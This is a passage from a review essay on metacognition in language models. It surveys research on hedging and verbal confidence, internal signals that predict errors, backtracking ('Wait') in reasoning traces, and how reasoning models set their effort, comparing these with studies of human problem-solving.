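These scores depend on how people understand hedges. A model might consistently use "perhaps" in an unusual way, for answers it gives nearly every time it is asked the same question. A listener who learned this usage could then read the model's uncertainty correctly, just as people learn that a particular colleague's "not bad" means excellent.

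Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged a model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing it. If "I think" appeared in sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value for that model was 0.8. They then checked whether the value held for new sentences.

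A phrase's value held fairly well for questions from the same set. GPT-5's confidence in a new sentence differed from the phrase's value by 0.11 on average, but by 0.26 when the value came from a different set. The values of different phrases were also close together, so a listener could learn little from the choice of phrase. The models ranked phrases similarly from one set to the next, but for most models this was largely because unhedged sentences were counted as their own category. Without these sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

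For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge. Even the difference between hedged and unhedged answers may come partly from the subject matter. In several models the phrases had higher values on question sets that the model answered more accurately, so a phrase's meaning shifted with the difficulty of the task. Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that told models they had good access to their own uncertainty. *MetaFaith* had found that such prompts improve faithfulness scores, but here the prompt brought the values of different phrases even closer together. It apparently made the models' doubt sound more appropriate to people without making their choice of words more informative.

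### A direction that controls hedging

Experiments that change a network's activations can show what causes a hedge. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on three small models in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They built a steering vector by the method used in the Gemma abstention study, but from questions a model had answered with either much or little expressed doubt. Adding the vector made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A vector made from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

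The vector controls the wording, but the wording followed the model's uncertainty only loosely. Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of the answer varied when they sampled it repeatedly. In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure's correlation with expressed doubt was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on the three sets of questions. The lowest figure exaggerates the mismatch because the model declined to answer 43 per cent of the questions in that set. A model that answers "I don't know" every time is consistent, so the measure counts it as certain. Answers that expressed doubt without declining were also rare, so the vector may have more to do with declining than with hedging.

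Ji and colleagues then used the vector to reduce the mismatch. Outside software estimated the model's uncertainty about a question and compared it with the doubt expressed in the answer. The more the uncertainty exceeded the doubt, the more of the vector the software added. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 32 to 22 per cent on average, while refusals rose from 19 to 28 per cent. After this change, uncertainty affects the hedge, but through the outside software. The original network may not have used its uncertainty in this way at all.

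### Where a requested rating comes from

The best evidence for a link inside the network concerns confidence ratings that people ask for. Such ratings also helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, and in both cases the open question is what the rating is based on. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's short answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. The network processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at the line break can depend on the request that follows.

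The researchers found that the network had already computed something about confidence at the line break. Steering the activations there towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the later rating, while steering one token further on had no effect. When they replaced the line-break activations for a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer to another question, the rating dropped, although the original question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence answers changed the rating much less. This makes it unlikely that the activations carried only the content of the answer.

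They also blocked some of the connections between positions in the text. Blocking the connections from the answer to the line break, or from the line break to the position where the network produced the rating, changed about a fifth of the ratings. Blocking the direct connections from the question and answer to the rating had no larger effect than a control condition. The rating therefore relies partly on a result that the network computes while reading the answer and retrieves later.

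That result contains more information than the probabilities the network gave to the words of its answer. Several measures based on those probabilities explained 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Changing the activations at the point where the network starts to produce an answer had no effect on the rating. This is a problem for a simple procedural reading, in which confidence comes from how the search for an answer went, because the network seems to evaluate the finished answer instead.

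Like the ratings in the abstention experiments, this signal could also be used to evaluate someone else's answer. The researchers supplied the answer as text, and they note that the network's activations at the line break are the same whether it has just produced that text or only read it. The experiment also does not explain spontaneous hedging, because the researchers checked that none of the answers contained hedging words. A model could have this signal and still write "probably" for reasons of style.

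### Training a model to report what it knows

Developers can try to create the missing link between words and signal. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes further training that matches a model's hedges to the spread of its own answers while trying to leave the answers unchanged. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first train a model to attach a number to each sentence, and reward it when the number matches its consistency over repeated samples. The model also has to predict how well its numbers match. If three of four sentences match, the true level is 0.75, and a prediction of 0.5 earns

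1 − (0.5 − 0.75)² = 0.94.

Training gives this extra credit only to answers with above-average faithfulness, so a model is not rewarded for correctly predicting that it will do badly. The method improved results by up to 63 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gains carried over from one set of questions to others. Afterwards, a second language model converts the numbers into phrases suited to the reader. The final hedge can match the first model's uncertainty well, but the second model chooses a word such as "probably" based on a number it was given.

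Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained a model's answers together with its reports of whether it knew them. They asked the model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A right answer with "yes" earned 2 points, a wrong answer with "yes" earned none, and "no" earned 1 point either way. If they had rewarded only agreement between the report and the answer, the model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no". They made many copies of the network with small random changes, scored each copy, and moved the network towards the changes that scored best.

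They measured sensitivity as

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where hits are the share of correctly answered questions that got a "yes", false alarms are the share of wrongly answered ones that did, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Before training, a small Qwen model said "yes" to 23 per cent of the questions it got right and 15 per cent of those it got wrong, giving a d′ of 0.29. Afterwards the shares were 70.5 and 31.4 per cent, and d′ was 0.54 + 0.48, or 1.02. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, scored 0.68. Its "yes" or "no" was correct for 91 per cent of questions, but it got 93 per cent of the questions right, so it would have done slightly better by always saying "yes".

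The effect of the training carried over to a prompt format that the training had not included. When the prompt allowed the Qwen model to reply "I don't know", the trained model either answered correctly or declined a question it would have got wrong 78 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent before training. This suggests that the model had learned more than how to respond to one kind of prompt.

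Park and colleagues also tried to rule out familiarity. They taught a smaller model facts about fictional events, then trained it to judge its knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The facts were new to the model before the teaching, but the teaching itself could have made them familiar. The researchers taught the model half of the questions and answers, and it then answered about half of the questions correctly. If those were mostly the ones it had been taught, it could have said "yes" at the right times just by recognising the questions. The experiment shows that training can attach words about knowledge to some signal, but not whether the signal tracks familiarity or successful recall.

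### What "I'm not sure" shows

A weather station with two thermometers could display "I'm not sure" whenever their readings differ by more than two degrees. The sentence is metarepresentational because it describes someone as uncertain, but it is caused by a gap between two readings, and nothing in the station represents being sure. A second station might show the same sentence whenever the temperature is below zero, because its designers expected its thermometers to fail in the cold. Someone looking at the displays could not tell the stations apart, and both could be useful.

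When a language model's hedge comes from style or policy, it resembles the display on the second station, and neither the procedural nor the metarepresentational reading fits it. Such a hedge can still help a user if it tends to accompany errors, as a historian's "probably" does. A flat tone is more dangerous because the user may give a guess as much weight as knowledge. The weaker partner posed the same danger in the experiment by Bahrami and colleagues.

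A hedge that depends on a signal like the one in Gemma would resemble the first station's display. The hedge expresses the concept of being unsure, but the network does not need that concept to produce it, whether the signal is a nonconceptual metarepresentation or a first-order estimate.

Shea and colleagues' second job suggests that the conceptual reading would also require being able to work out what follows from "I'm not sure", such as asking a colleague or trusting one's next answer on the same subject less. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites experiments in which people could adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done, but language models struggled to. A model that produces the right words at the right moments but draws no conclusions from them may have learned only the first job.

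## Backtracking and self-verification in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. It often writes a phrase such as "Wait, that can't be right" in its working, then rechecks a step or tries another approach. Like a hedge, the phrase expresses doubt, but it also affects what the model does next.

### A short trace

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers, using each only once, to reach a target. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The following invented trace shows how a model might solve it.

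| Step | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 − 25 = 5. | First-order work on the puzzle |
| 2 | 5 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 32. | First-order work, giving a candidate answer |
| 3 | Wait, | Control: the model continues instead of answering |
| 4 | that uses the 4 twice. | Monitoring: a check of the candidate against the rules |
| 5 | (5 + 3) × 4 is also 32. | Control: a revised candidate |
| 6 | That uses each number once. | Monitoring: a check of the new candidate |
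| 7 | Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. | Control: the model stops |

Researchers call checks like those in steps 4 and 6 verification, and the change of course between steps 3 and 5 backtracking.

The model writes "Wait" before it writes what is wrong. The same text could be produced in two ways. The network may already have registered a problem with step 2, in which case some monitoring took place before step 3 that the text does not show. Or "Wait" may be a common word after a candidate answer, and the model found the problem only by continuing the sentence.

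### How training produces checking

Developers first train a network to continue text, some of which shows people correcting themselves. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems with known answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that end in a right answer more likely. This can encourage the model to check its work even if nobody rewards checking directly.

Suppose a model backtracks in 10 of every 100 attempts, and gets half of those right but only a fifth of the others. It then has 5 successes with backtracking and 18 without, so backtracking appears in 22 per cent of its successes. If each round of training made its attempts resemble its previous successes, the share of attempts with backtracking would rise from 10 to 22, 41 and then 63 per cent. If the model never backtracked, there would be no backtracking for training to reinforce.

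Gandhi and colleagues found this kind of dependence on the starting point. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen, which already verified and backtracked more often, reached about 60 per cent, while Llama reached about 30. When they first trained Llama on example solutions that included backtracking, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, but filler text of the same length did not help. Llama had therefore lacked a way of searching that it could learn from failed searches.

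Late in training, Qwen stopped writing evaluations such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" but still moved on from failures, listing attempts until one reached the target.

Models can become more accurate at mathematics without starting to write "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base networks that hardly ever used the word. The models' accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Of 14 models that learned from written reasoning traces, 13 picked it up. Once a model used the word, reinforcement learning could change how often it did so. In OLMo-3, one form of reinforcement learning raised the rate from about 5 to 12 per thousand tokens. The researchers' own form removed the word from a small model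 that they had taught to use it. Frequent use of "wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to check itself, and a model that doesn't use the word may still be checking.

The word "wait" can nevertheless carry information about errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that differed only in one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47 per cent of the solutions with an error and 20 per cent of those without; afterwards, it followed 74 and 25 per cent. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the model had become better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, though it also raised somewhat more false alarms.

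Counts of behaviours are less reliable than counts of words, because researchers often use another language model to label the behaviours, as Gandhi and colleagues did. Kou and colleagues compared the labels of two such models with those of a panel of experts on 60 sentences. According to the experts' labels, revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, while one model's labels showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent.

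### A state that comes before "Wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for activations that precede backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training it further. They ran the same reasoning traces through both networks and averaged each network's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the overall average to get a steering vector for each network.

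Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, and the vector from the base network worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither vector made the base network backtrack. Reasoning training had thus made an existing internal state trigger backtracking, much as Ferrando and colleagues think later training reused existing features to control abstention. The base network's vector did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract.

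It is unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues found it active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and they also found backtracking without it. A signal that tracked errors should be more selective. Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several influences on backtracking, and they studied only one reasoning model.

They also noticed that adding random noise to the activations made "Wait" more frequent while the output stayed coherent. The procedural reading predicts this if the model backtracks when its processing is disrupted. But the noise could also make the model write worse lines, which it then corrects, or make many unlikely words more likely, including "Wait".

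### Activations that predict errors

A reasoning model's activations contain information about whether an answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided reasoning traces into pieces that each ended in an intermediate answer. They trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict whether each answer was correct. A right answer usually had at least a 70 per cent chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, and with the best probes the chance exceeded 90 per cent. The probes could partly predict correctness before the model had written the answer.

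The researchers tested whether the model made full use of this information. Outside software stopped a small reasoning model at the first answer that the probe rated more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Accuracy stayed at 88.6 per cent, and the model wrote 19 per cent fewer tokens. Without the software, the model had kept working after its activations already indicated a right answer. On Shea and colleagues' definition, such information is like the record of age in a tree's rings unless the network uses it for control, and here the network made little use of it in deciding when to stop. But training that rewards only right answers does not encourage a model to save effort, so the network might use the signal with a very high threshold for stopping.

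The signal may also track something narrower than correctness. Probes for one model transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but scored 56 and 63 per cent on logic problems, not far above chance.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a small Qwen model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, although a probe separated the two with a score of 95 per cent. A probe of the first step alone scored 79 per cent, while a simple classifier based on the word frequencies in that step scored 59 per cent. A better text classifier might have scored higher.

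The probe's error scores might have reflected only how hard the problem was. To check, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions got higher error scores in the ordinary models. The researchers found no such difference in the one reasoning model they tested, but it had produced both right and wrong solutions to only 14 problems.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve reasoning. Subtracting the "error" direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most four points. Asking the model to try again only when its answer was in fact wrong raised it by one point. They concluded that the signal is diagnostic and has no causal role, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that changing the signal does not repair the reasoning. The signal could still prompt a model to check its work, and none of the experiments measured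 whether changing it made a model check more often.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It approved 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27 per cent of the wrong ones it had approved. Activations at the line break after the answer, which also affect Gemma's confidence ratings, predicted which errors it would reject far better than its stated confidence did. When the researchers corrupted the activations for the answer itself, restoring those at the line break brought back some of Gemma's ability to detect errors.

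An internal signal therefore affects the result when a model is prompted to check an answer. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to start backtracking, but they did not test this. Gemma was also better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than its own wrong answers. Its d′ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for the most plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones. This suggests a general process for judging how well an answer fits a question, whatever the answer's source. A model's own errors are harder for it to detect because the same network already favored them over other answers.

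### Most checks confirm the first answer

If reasoning models monitored their answers well, checking should often correct wrong ones. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and compared each candidate answer in a trace with the next. The answer stayed the same in more than 90 per cent of these comparisons, and for most models it changed from wrong to right in less than 2 per cent.

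A check on a right answer ought to confirm it, so these percentages alone do not show poor monitoring. The gain in accuracy is more informative. The text after the first candidate answer used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If a model's accuracy rises from 70 to 73 per cent, for example, checking has on balance corrected only one in ten of its wrong first answers. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect from good monitoring.

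Kang and colleagues trained other models on traces with varying amounts of checking. The models trained on the most checking scored about four points higher than those trained on the least, but nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers. Their explanation is that traces with more checking contain more ways of solving each problem. If so, the checking in a trace can be useful for training even when it corrected nothing in the original solution.

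Reasoning models also struggle to recover from a bad start. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite work by Luo and colleagues in which models that began with a poor approach lost nearly 20 per cent in performance and seldom recovered through later checking. Liu and colleagues, in their survey, cite evidence that reasoning models can even reinforce their own errors by reflecting on them, while remaining highly confident.

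### An unwritten first guess

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The First Impression Problem* that a model keeps checking a correct answer when its written reasoning contradicts the guess it made as soon as it read the question. In one of their examples, a model first guesses that "strawberry" has two r's. It then correctly counts three but keeps rechecking.

To measure such guesses, they made models skip the working and answer 64 times. For each set of questions, they split the traces in half by how far the guesses were from the final answer. Traces in the half with the larger gap were 21 to 43 per cent longer. In two models they examined in more detail, the working up to the first answer was about equally long whatever the gap, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

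They then changed one model's guesses by training it on statements about particular words. After learning false letter counts for words it had previously guessed well, the model wrote 455 tokens on average when counting those letters, compared with 356 for a version trained on false counts for other words. After learning true counts for words it had guessed badly, it wrote 412 tokens, compared with 601 for a similar control.

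This is the best evidence here that something other than the written steps affects how much a model checks. It resembles Carruthers's gatekeeper between plans. But the guess and the count are both estimates of how many r's a word contains, so the conflict between them can be entirely first-order. These experiments do not show that anything in the network represents the conflict itself. The model may also write the guess into its later working, for instance as "Wait, I thought it was two", and that text may then prompt further checks.

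In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the first answer appeared. This shortened the reasoning that followed by 31 to 53 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. They think the deletion removed the source of the guess, but the model would also need the question to check its answer.

### Text that the model reads back

When a model produces step 4 of the Countdown trace, step 2 is already part of its input. To see that the 4 appears twice, the model only has to read the expression and know the rules, like a teacher marking a pupil's work. Checking one's own written work is first-order when the check concerns only the numbers.

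There is good evidence that models can work this way. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the working of four reasoning models. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in its working in 43 per cent of school-level problems and 82 per cent of harder ones. The other three, from DeepSeek's R1 family, rarely did so, yet gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of the school-level problems after their working had reached a wrong conclusion. Their networks apparently registered the error without writing a correction.

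When the smallest R1 model reached a wrong conclusion without any planted error, it recovered in its final answer only about one time in nine. This is not fully comparable to recovery from planted errors, since models' own errors tend to occur on problems they find hard. But it matches Gemma's greater success at rejecting other people's answers, and neither result suggests that the models have privileged access to their own reasoning.

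Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied how a model trained only on the arithmetic game Countdown checks its answers. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text, could stop the model from verifying its answers. The heads mainly responsible retrieve information from the immediately preceding token, which fits a process that compares a number just written with the target.

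Text alone can also be enough to start a correction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) concerns models that wander off topic, then correct themselves and start again, and it reports that off-topic text supplied by the researchers could prompt the restart. Certain features inside the model nevertheless looked like an internal alarm. Across 146 episodes of self-correction, they were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in episodes without a correction, and in one typical episode they began to change before the model wrote that it was correcting itself.

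A network can also change its answer without writing out its reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the leading answer to multiple-choice questions in models that reason through internal steps instead of text. In 32 per cent of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another permanently replaced it. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question, against 25 per cent by chance. Such reversals need no monitoring either. In the accumulator model, the count for "dense" can overtake the count for "sparse" as evidence comes in, before anything assesses how reliable either count is.

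A network's internal signals are also responses to text. Unless someone intervenes, its activations, and so its probability of writing "Wait", are the same whether it produced the trace or only read it. These responses may depend on what a line says, which any competent reader could notice, or on how this particular network processes the line, such as how narrowly one candidate beat another. Only the second kind of response would support the procedural reading.

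### "I made a mistake"

Sometimes a model writes "I made a mistake" where it could have written "that uses the 4 twice". This looks like conceptual metacognition because it refers to the writer and calls an action an error. But Carruthers's point about the monkey's memory test applies here: people can describe a strategy in mental terms even if nobody uses those terms to carry it out. We could describe the Countdown trace as "when the model doubted its answer, it reconsidered", but the model only needs to compare an expression with the rules and write another if they conflict.

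Within the trace, "I made a mistake" may work just as "Wait" does, by making a new attempt the most likely continuation. Phan and colleagues had software add "Wait" whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, which improved accuracy on problems with planted errors. The model's own doubt had not produced the word, so its effect came from its place in the text. One could replace "I made a mistake" with "The line above is wrong" and compare the revisions. If they were equally good, the reference to the self would not be improving them.

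The conceptual reading would also require the model to draw conclusions about itself, as with "I'm not sure". A person who notices that they misread a rule may recheck other steps where they relied on it. Rewriting the faulty line does not require this kind of inference.

### What would show an internal trigger

To show that a signal about the network's own processing starts a check, researchers would have to change the signal while keeping the text fixed, and find that "Wait" became more or less likely at the next point where the model could write it. They would have to measure the effect there because anything the model writes afterwards could also prompt a check. Removing the signal should also make spontaneous checks rarer, while leaving the model able to find the same error when asked to look. If the model can no longer find the error when asked, the intervention may only have damaged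 its arithmetic.

The signal should also depend on the particular network. Researchers could test this by giving two models the same correct lines, including some that are difficult for only one of the models to process. If each model stopped to check the lines that were difficult for it, mistakes in the text could not explain the difference. Ward and colleagues' vector affects backtracking, as required, but nobody has shown that it tracks difficulty. The probes track correctness, but it has not been shown that what they detect starts a check.

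*AhaPro* (2026) uses a complementary design. It starts from a point in the model's written reasoning where a conflict has arisen, then keeps or removes the reasoning before that point. It separately varies whether the model gets support from an independent search for candidate answers. Comparing these conditions can show how much a revision depends on the earlier written reasoning, but it cannot by itself identify an internal trigger, because removing text also changes the activations.

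## How reasoning models adjust their effort

A reasoning model can stop too late, by rechecking an answer that is already right, or too early, by accepting a wrong first answer. People also have to decide when to stop working on a problem, and psychologists have studied how they decide by asking them how confident they are as they work.

### When people stop thinking

Valerie Thompson and colleagues had people give the first answer that came to mind for each problem, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider before answering again. Ackerman and Thompson report in *Meta-Reasoning* (2017) that when the first answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering it and changed it more often. The feeling of rightness depends heavily on fluency, which is how easily an answer comes to mind. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than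 the ball, most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. That answer feels right because it comes quickly, but the ball costs 5 cents.

People are usually less confident in answers that took them longer. If they worked on every problem until their confidence reached a fixed target, as in Nelson and Narens's account of studying, they would end up about equally confident however long they took. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed a diminishing criterion, in which people settle for less confidence the longer they work on a problem.

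In one experiment, 44 students solved 30 puzzles such as finding the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (it is "apple"). They rated their confidence after three seconds, every 15 seconds after that, and when they answered. Confidence rose while they worked on a puzzle, but it ended lower on the puzzles that took longest. In one group, the first rating averaged 33 per cent on the second-fastest quarter of puzzles, and the students kept working. On the slowest quarter, they submitted answers at the same average confidence. Letting students respond "don't know" did not change the pattern. The two averages come from different puzzles, though, and a rating after three seconds may reflect hope of finding a word more than confidence in one.

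A falling criterion can be sensible. Let a right answer be worth V, and let another minute of thinking cost c. If p is the present chance of being right and q is the chance after another minute, thinking on pays when

V × (q − p) > c.

Suppose V is 10 and c is 1, and two people are each 33 per cent sure of their present answer. One would be 50 per cent sure after another minute, so continuing gains 1.7, which is more than c. The other has been stuck for a while and would only reach 38 per cent, so continuing gains 0.5, which is less than c, and this person should stop.

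This rule depends on q − p, which is how much more thinking would help this particular thinker, whereas the opt-out rule depends on the chance that an answer is right, which can be a fact about the world. Effort is therefore a more promising place than abstention to look for a signal about the system's own processing. However, a thinker could also estimate q − p from the type of problem, having learned that persistence helps with crosswords but not with trivia questions.

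*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) reports three experiments on giving up, with 596 people. In the first, 42 Israeli students solved word analogies, gaining two points for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one and getting none if they withdrew the answer, so the opt-out rule sets the threshold at 50 per cent confidence. Submitted answers had an average confidence of 73 per cent, and 74 per cent were right. Withdrawn answers had an average confidence of 30 per cent, and 30 per cent were right. Confidence in submitted answers fell with time (a correlation of −0.37), while confidence in withdrawn answers had no significant relation to time. People thus seem to lower their threshold for answering as time passes but keep a steady one for giving up. Because the students had to choose an answer before withdrawing it, the experiment is better evidence about which answers they gave up than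 about how much time giving up would have saved.

### What sets a model's effort

At each step, a reasoning model assigns some probability to the token that marks the end of its reasoning. Once the software samples that token, the model begins its answer. A model's effort usually means the number of tokens it writes before then, which depends on several things, some of them outside the model.

Users and developers can choose an effort setting. OpenAI offers developers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", although GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model in late 2026, does not accept "none". ChatGPT has levels from Instant to Extra High and a separate Pro option. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company's effort setting becomes part of the prompt, so the network processes it like any other text. Anthropic describes the setting as soft guidance. Google's *New Gemini API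 updates for Gemini 3* similarly describes that model's levels as "relative guidelines". In Gemini 2.5, developers could instead set a maximum number of tokens, according to Google Cloud.

Effort settings can affect more than the length of a model's reasoning. In Anthropic's coding tool, a higher level also makes Claude read more files, run more checks and get further through a task before consulting the user, according to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At a lower level, Claude is more likely to ask for missing information.

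A router is software outside the models that sends each question to one of several models or settings. Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of a router in ChatGPT that picked the most suitable model for each question. OpenAI has since relied less on switching between models. In August 2026, it began using one model for both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

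Training can also teach a model when to write any working, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. Claude may answer a simple factual question immediately but work through a problem with several steps, and at the default setting it almost always writes some working. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes the feature as always on in Claude Fable 5.1. Training has made the network more likely to begin working after some inputs than after others, and Anthropic describes this by writing that the model "decides" when to think. Anthropic also advises developers that adding "Please think hard before responding" to a request encourages working.

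Software outside a model can also stop it. Some researchers have done this with a correctness probe, while commercial systems use a token limit. OpenAI warns developers that a response can reach the limit before the model has written any visible answer, and recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

### A setting that may work as a ceiling

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the effort setting in two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six reasoning tasks at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the number of tokens hardly changed between low and high. It changed more on longer tasks, but the differences between tasks were far larger. Hu and Wang concluded that the setting works as an upper limit, while a policy learned in training determines how many tokens the model uses on each problem.

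Hu and Wang mainly asked whether the models write more on problems that take people longer. De Varda and colleagues had earlier found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's working correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average within a task, and at 0.97 across seven tasks. Hu and Wang found correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 within tasks, and about 0.89 across tasks at every effort setting. They took this stability as a sign that the match with human times is a lasting product of training. But by their own reasoning, a setting that barely changes the length cannot test whether changing the length would disturb the match.

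Other studies give mixed results. Comparing effort is difficult because people take longer over longer questions simply to read them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which concerns choosing the best explanation of some facts, question length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. The correlation between GPT-OSS-120B's token counts and people's response times remained highly significant after the researchers controlled for length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that both people and models put more effort into harder content-moderation decisions. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with invented words, although OpenAI's o4-mini did write more on the items that took people longer.

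### Difficult for people or difficult for the model

A correlation with human response times could arise because the same problems are difficult for people and the model, or because the model writes more on problems that look difficult to people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score based on how students had done. They also had models attempt the problems several times to measure each model's success rate.

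They then trained probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B. The probe columns show how closely the probe's ranking of problems matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The accuracy figures come from other sets of mathematics problems.

| Effort setting | Accuracy | Probe for human difficulty | Probe for the model's success rate |
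|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The activations contain information about both human difficulty and the model's own success, but human difficulty is easier to read. Much of human difficulty is visible in the question itself. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.74 for human difficulty, but 0.25 to 0.42 for GPT-OSS-20B's success. The probe for success became less accurate at higher effort, perhaps partly because the researchers estimated success from five attempts per problem. As more problems reach five out of five, fewer differences remain to predict.

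Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find difficult, even when it could solve them reliably. This would be the clearest case of a model's effort not matching its need, but their plots do not establish it. Length went up with human difficulty and down with the model's success rate, which would happen if both kinds of difficulty affected length, or if only one did and the two were correlated. A better test would use only problems that the model solves every time and check whether it still writes more on those that students found difficult.

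In the reverse case, people can solve a problem that the model cannot. *m2sv* (2026) tests whether models can relate a map to a street-level photograph. On the items that people found hardest, human accuracy fell only a little, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell towards chance, even though it wrote the most on those items. A small Qwen model became more accurate after further training on the task, and it wrote short reasoning of nearly constant length. Evidently, adjusting length to difficulty does not guarantee good answers, and accuracy can sometimes improve without it.

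If the length of a model's reasoning depended only on how hard people find a problem, the model would reason too long about competition problems it can solve easily and stop too early on tasks such as counting letters, which look trivial to people.

### Overthinking and stopping early

Thinking longer should help only where the chance of being right can still rise. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found this pattern by sampling many solutions to each question and comparing each solution's length with the average length of the correct ones. Length made little difference to accuracy on easy questions or on those the model almost never solved. On questions the model solved some of the time, accuracy was highest when a solution was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and it fell when the solution was much shorter or much longer.

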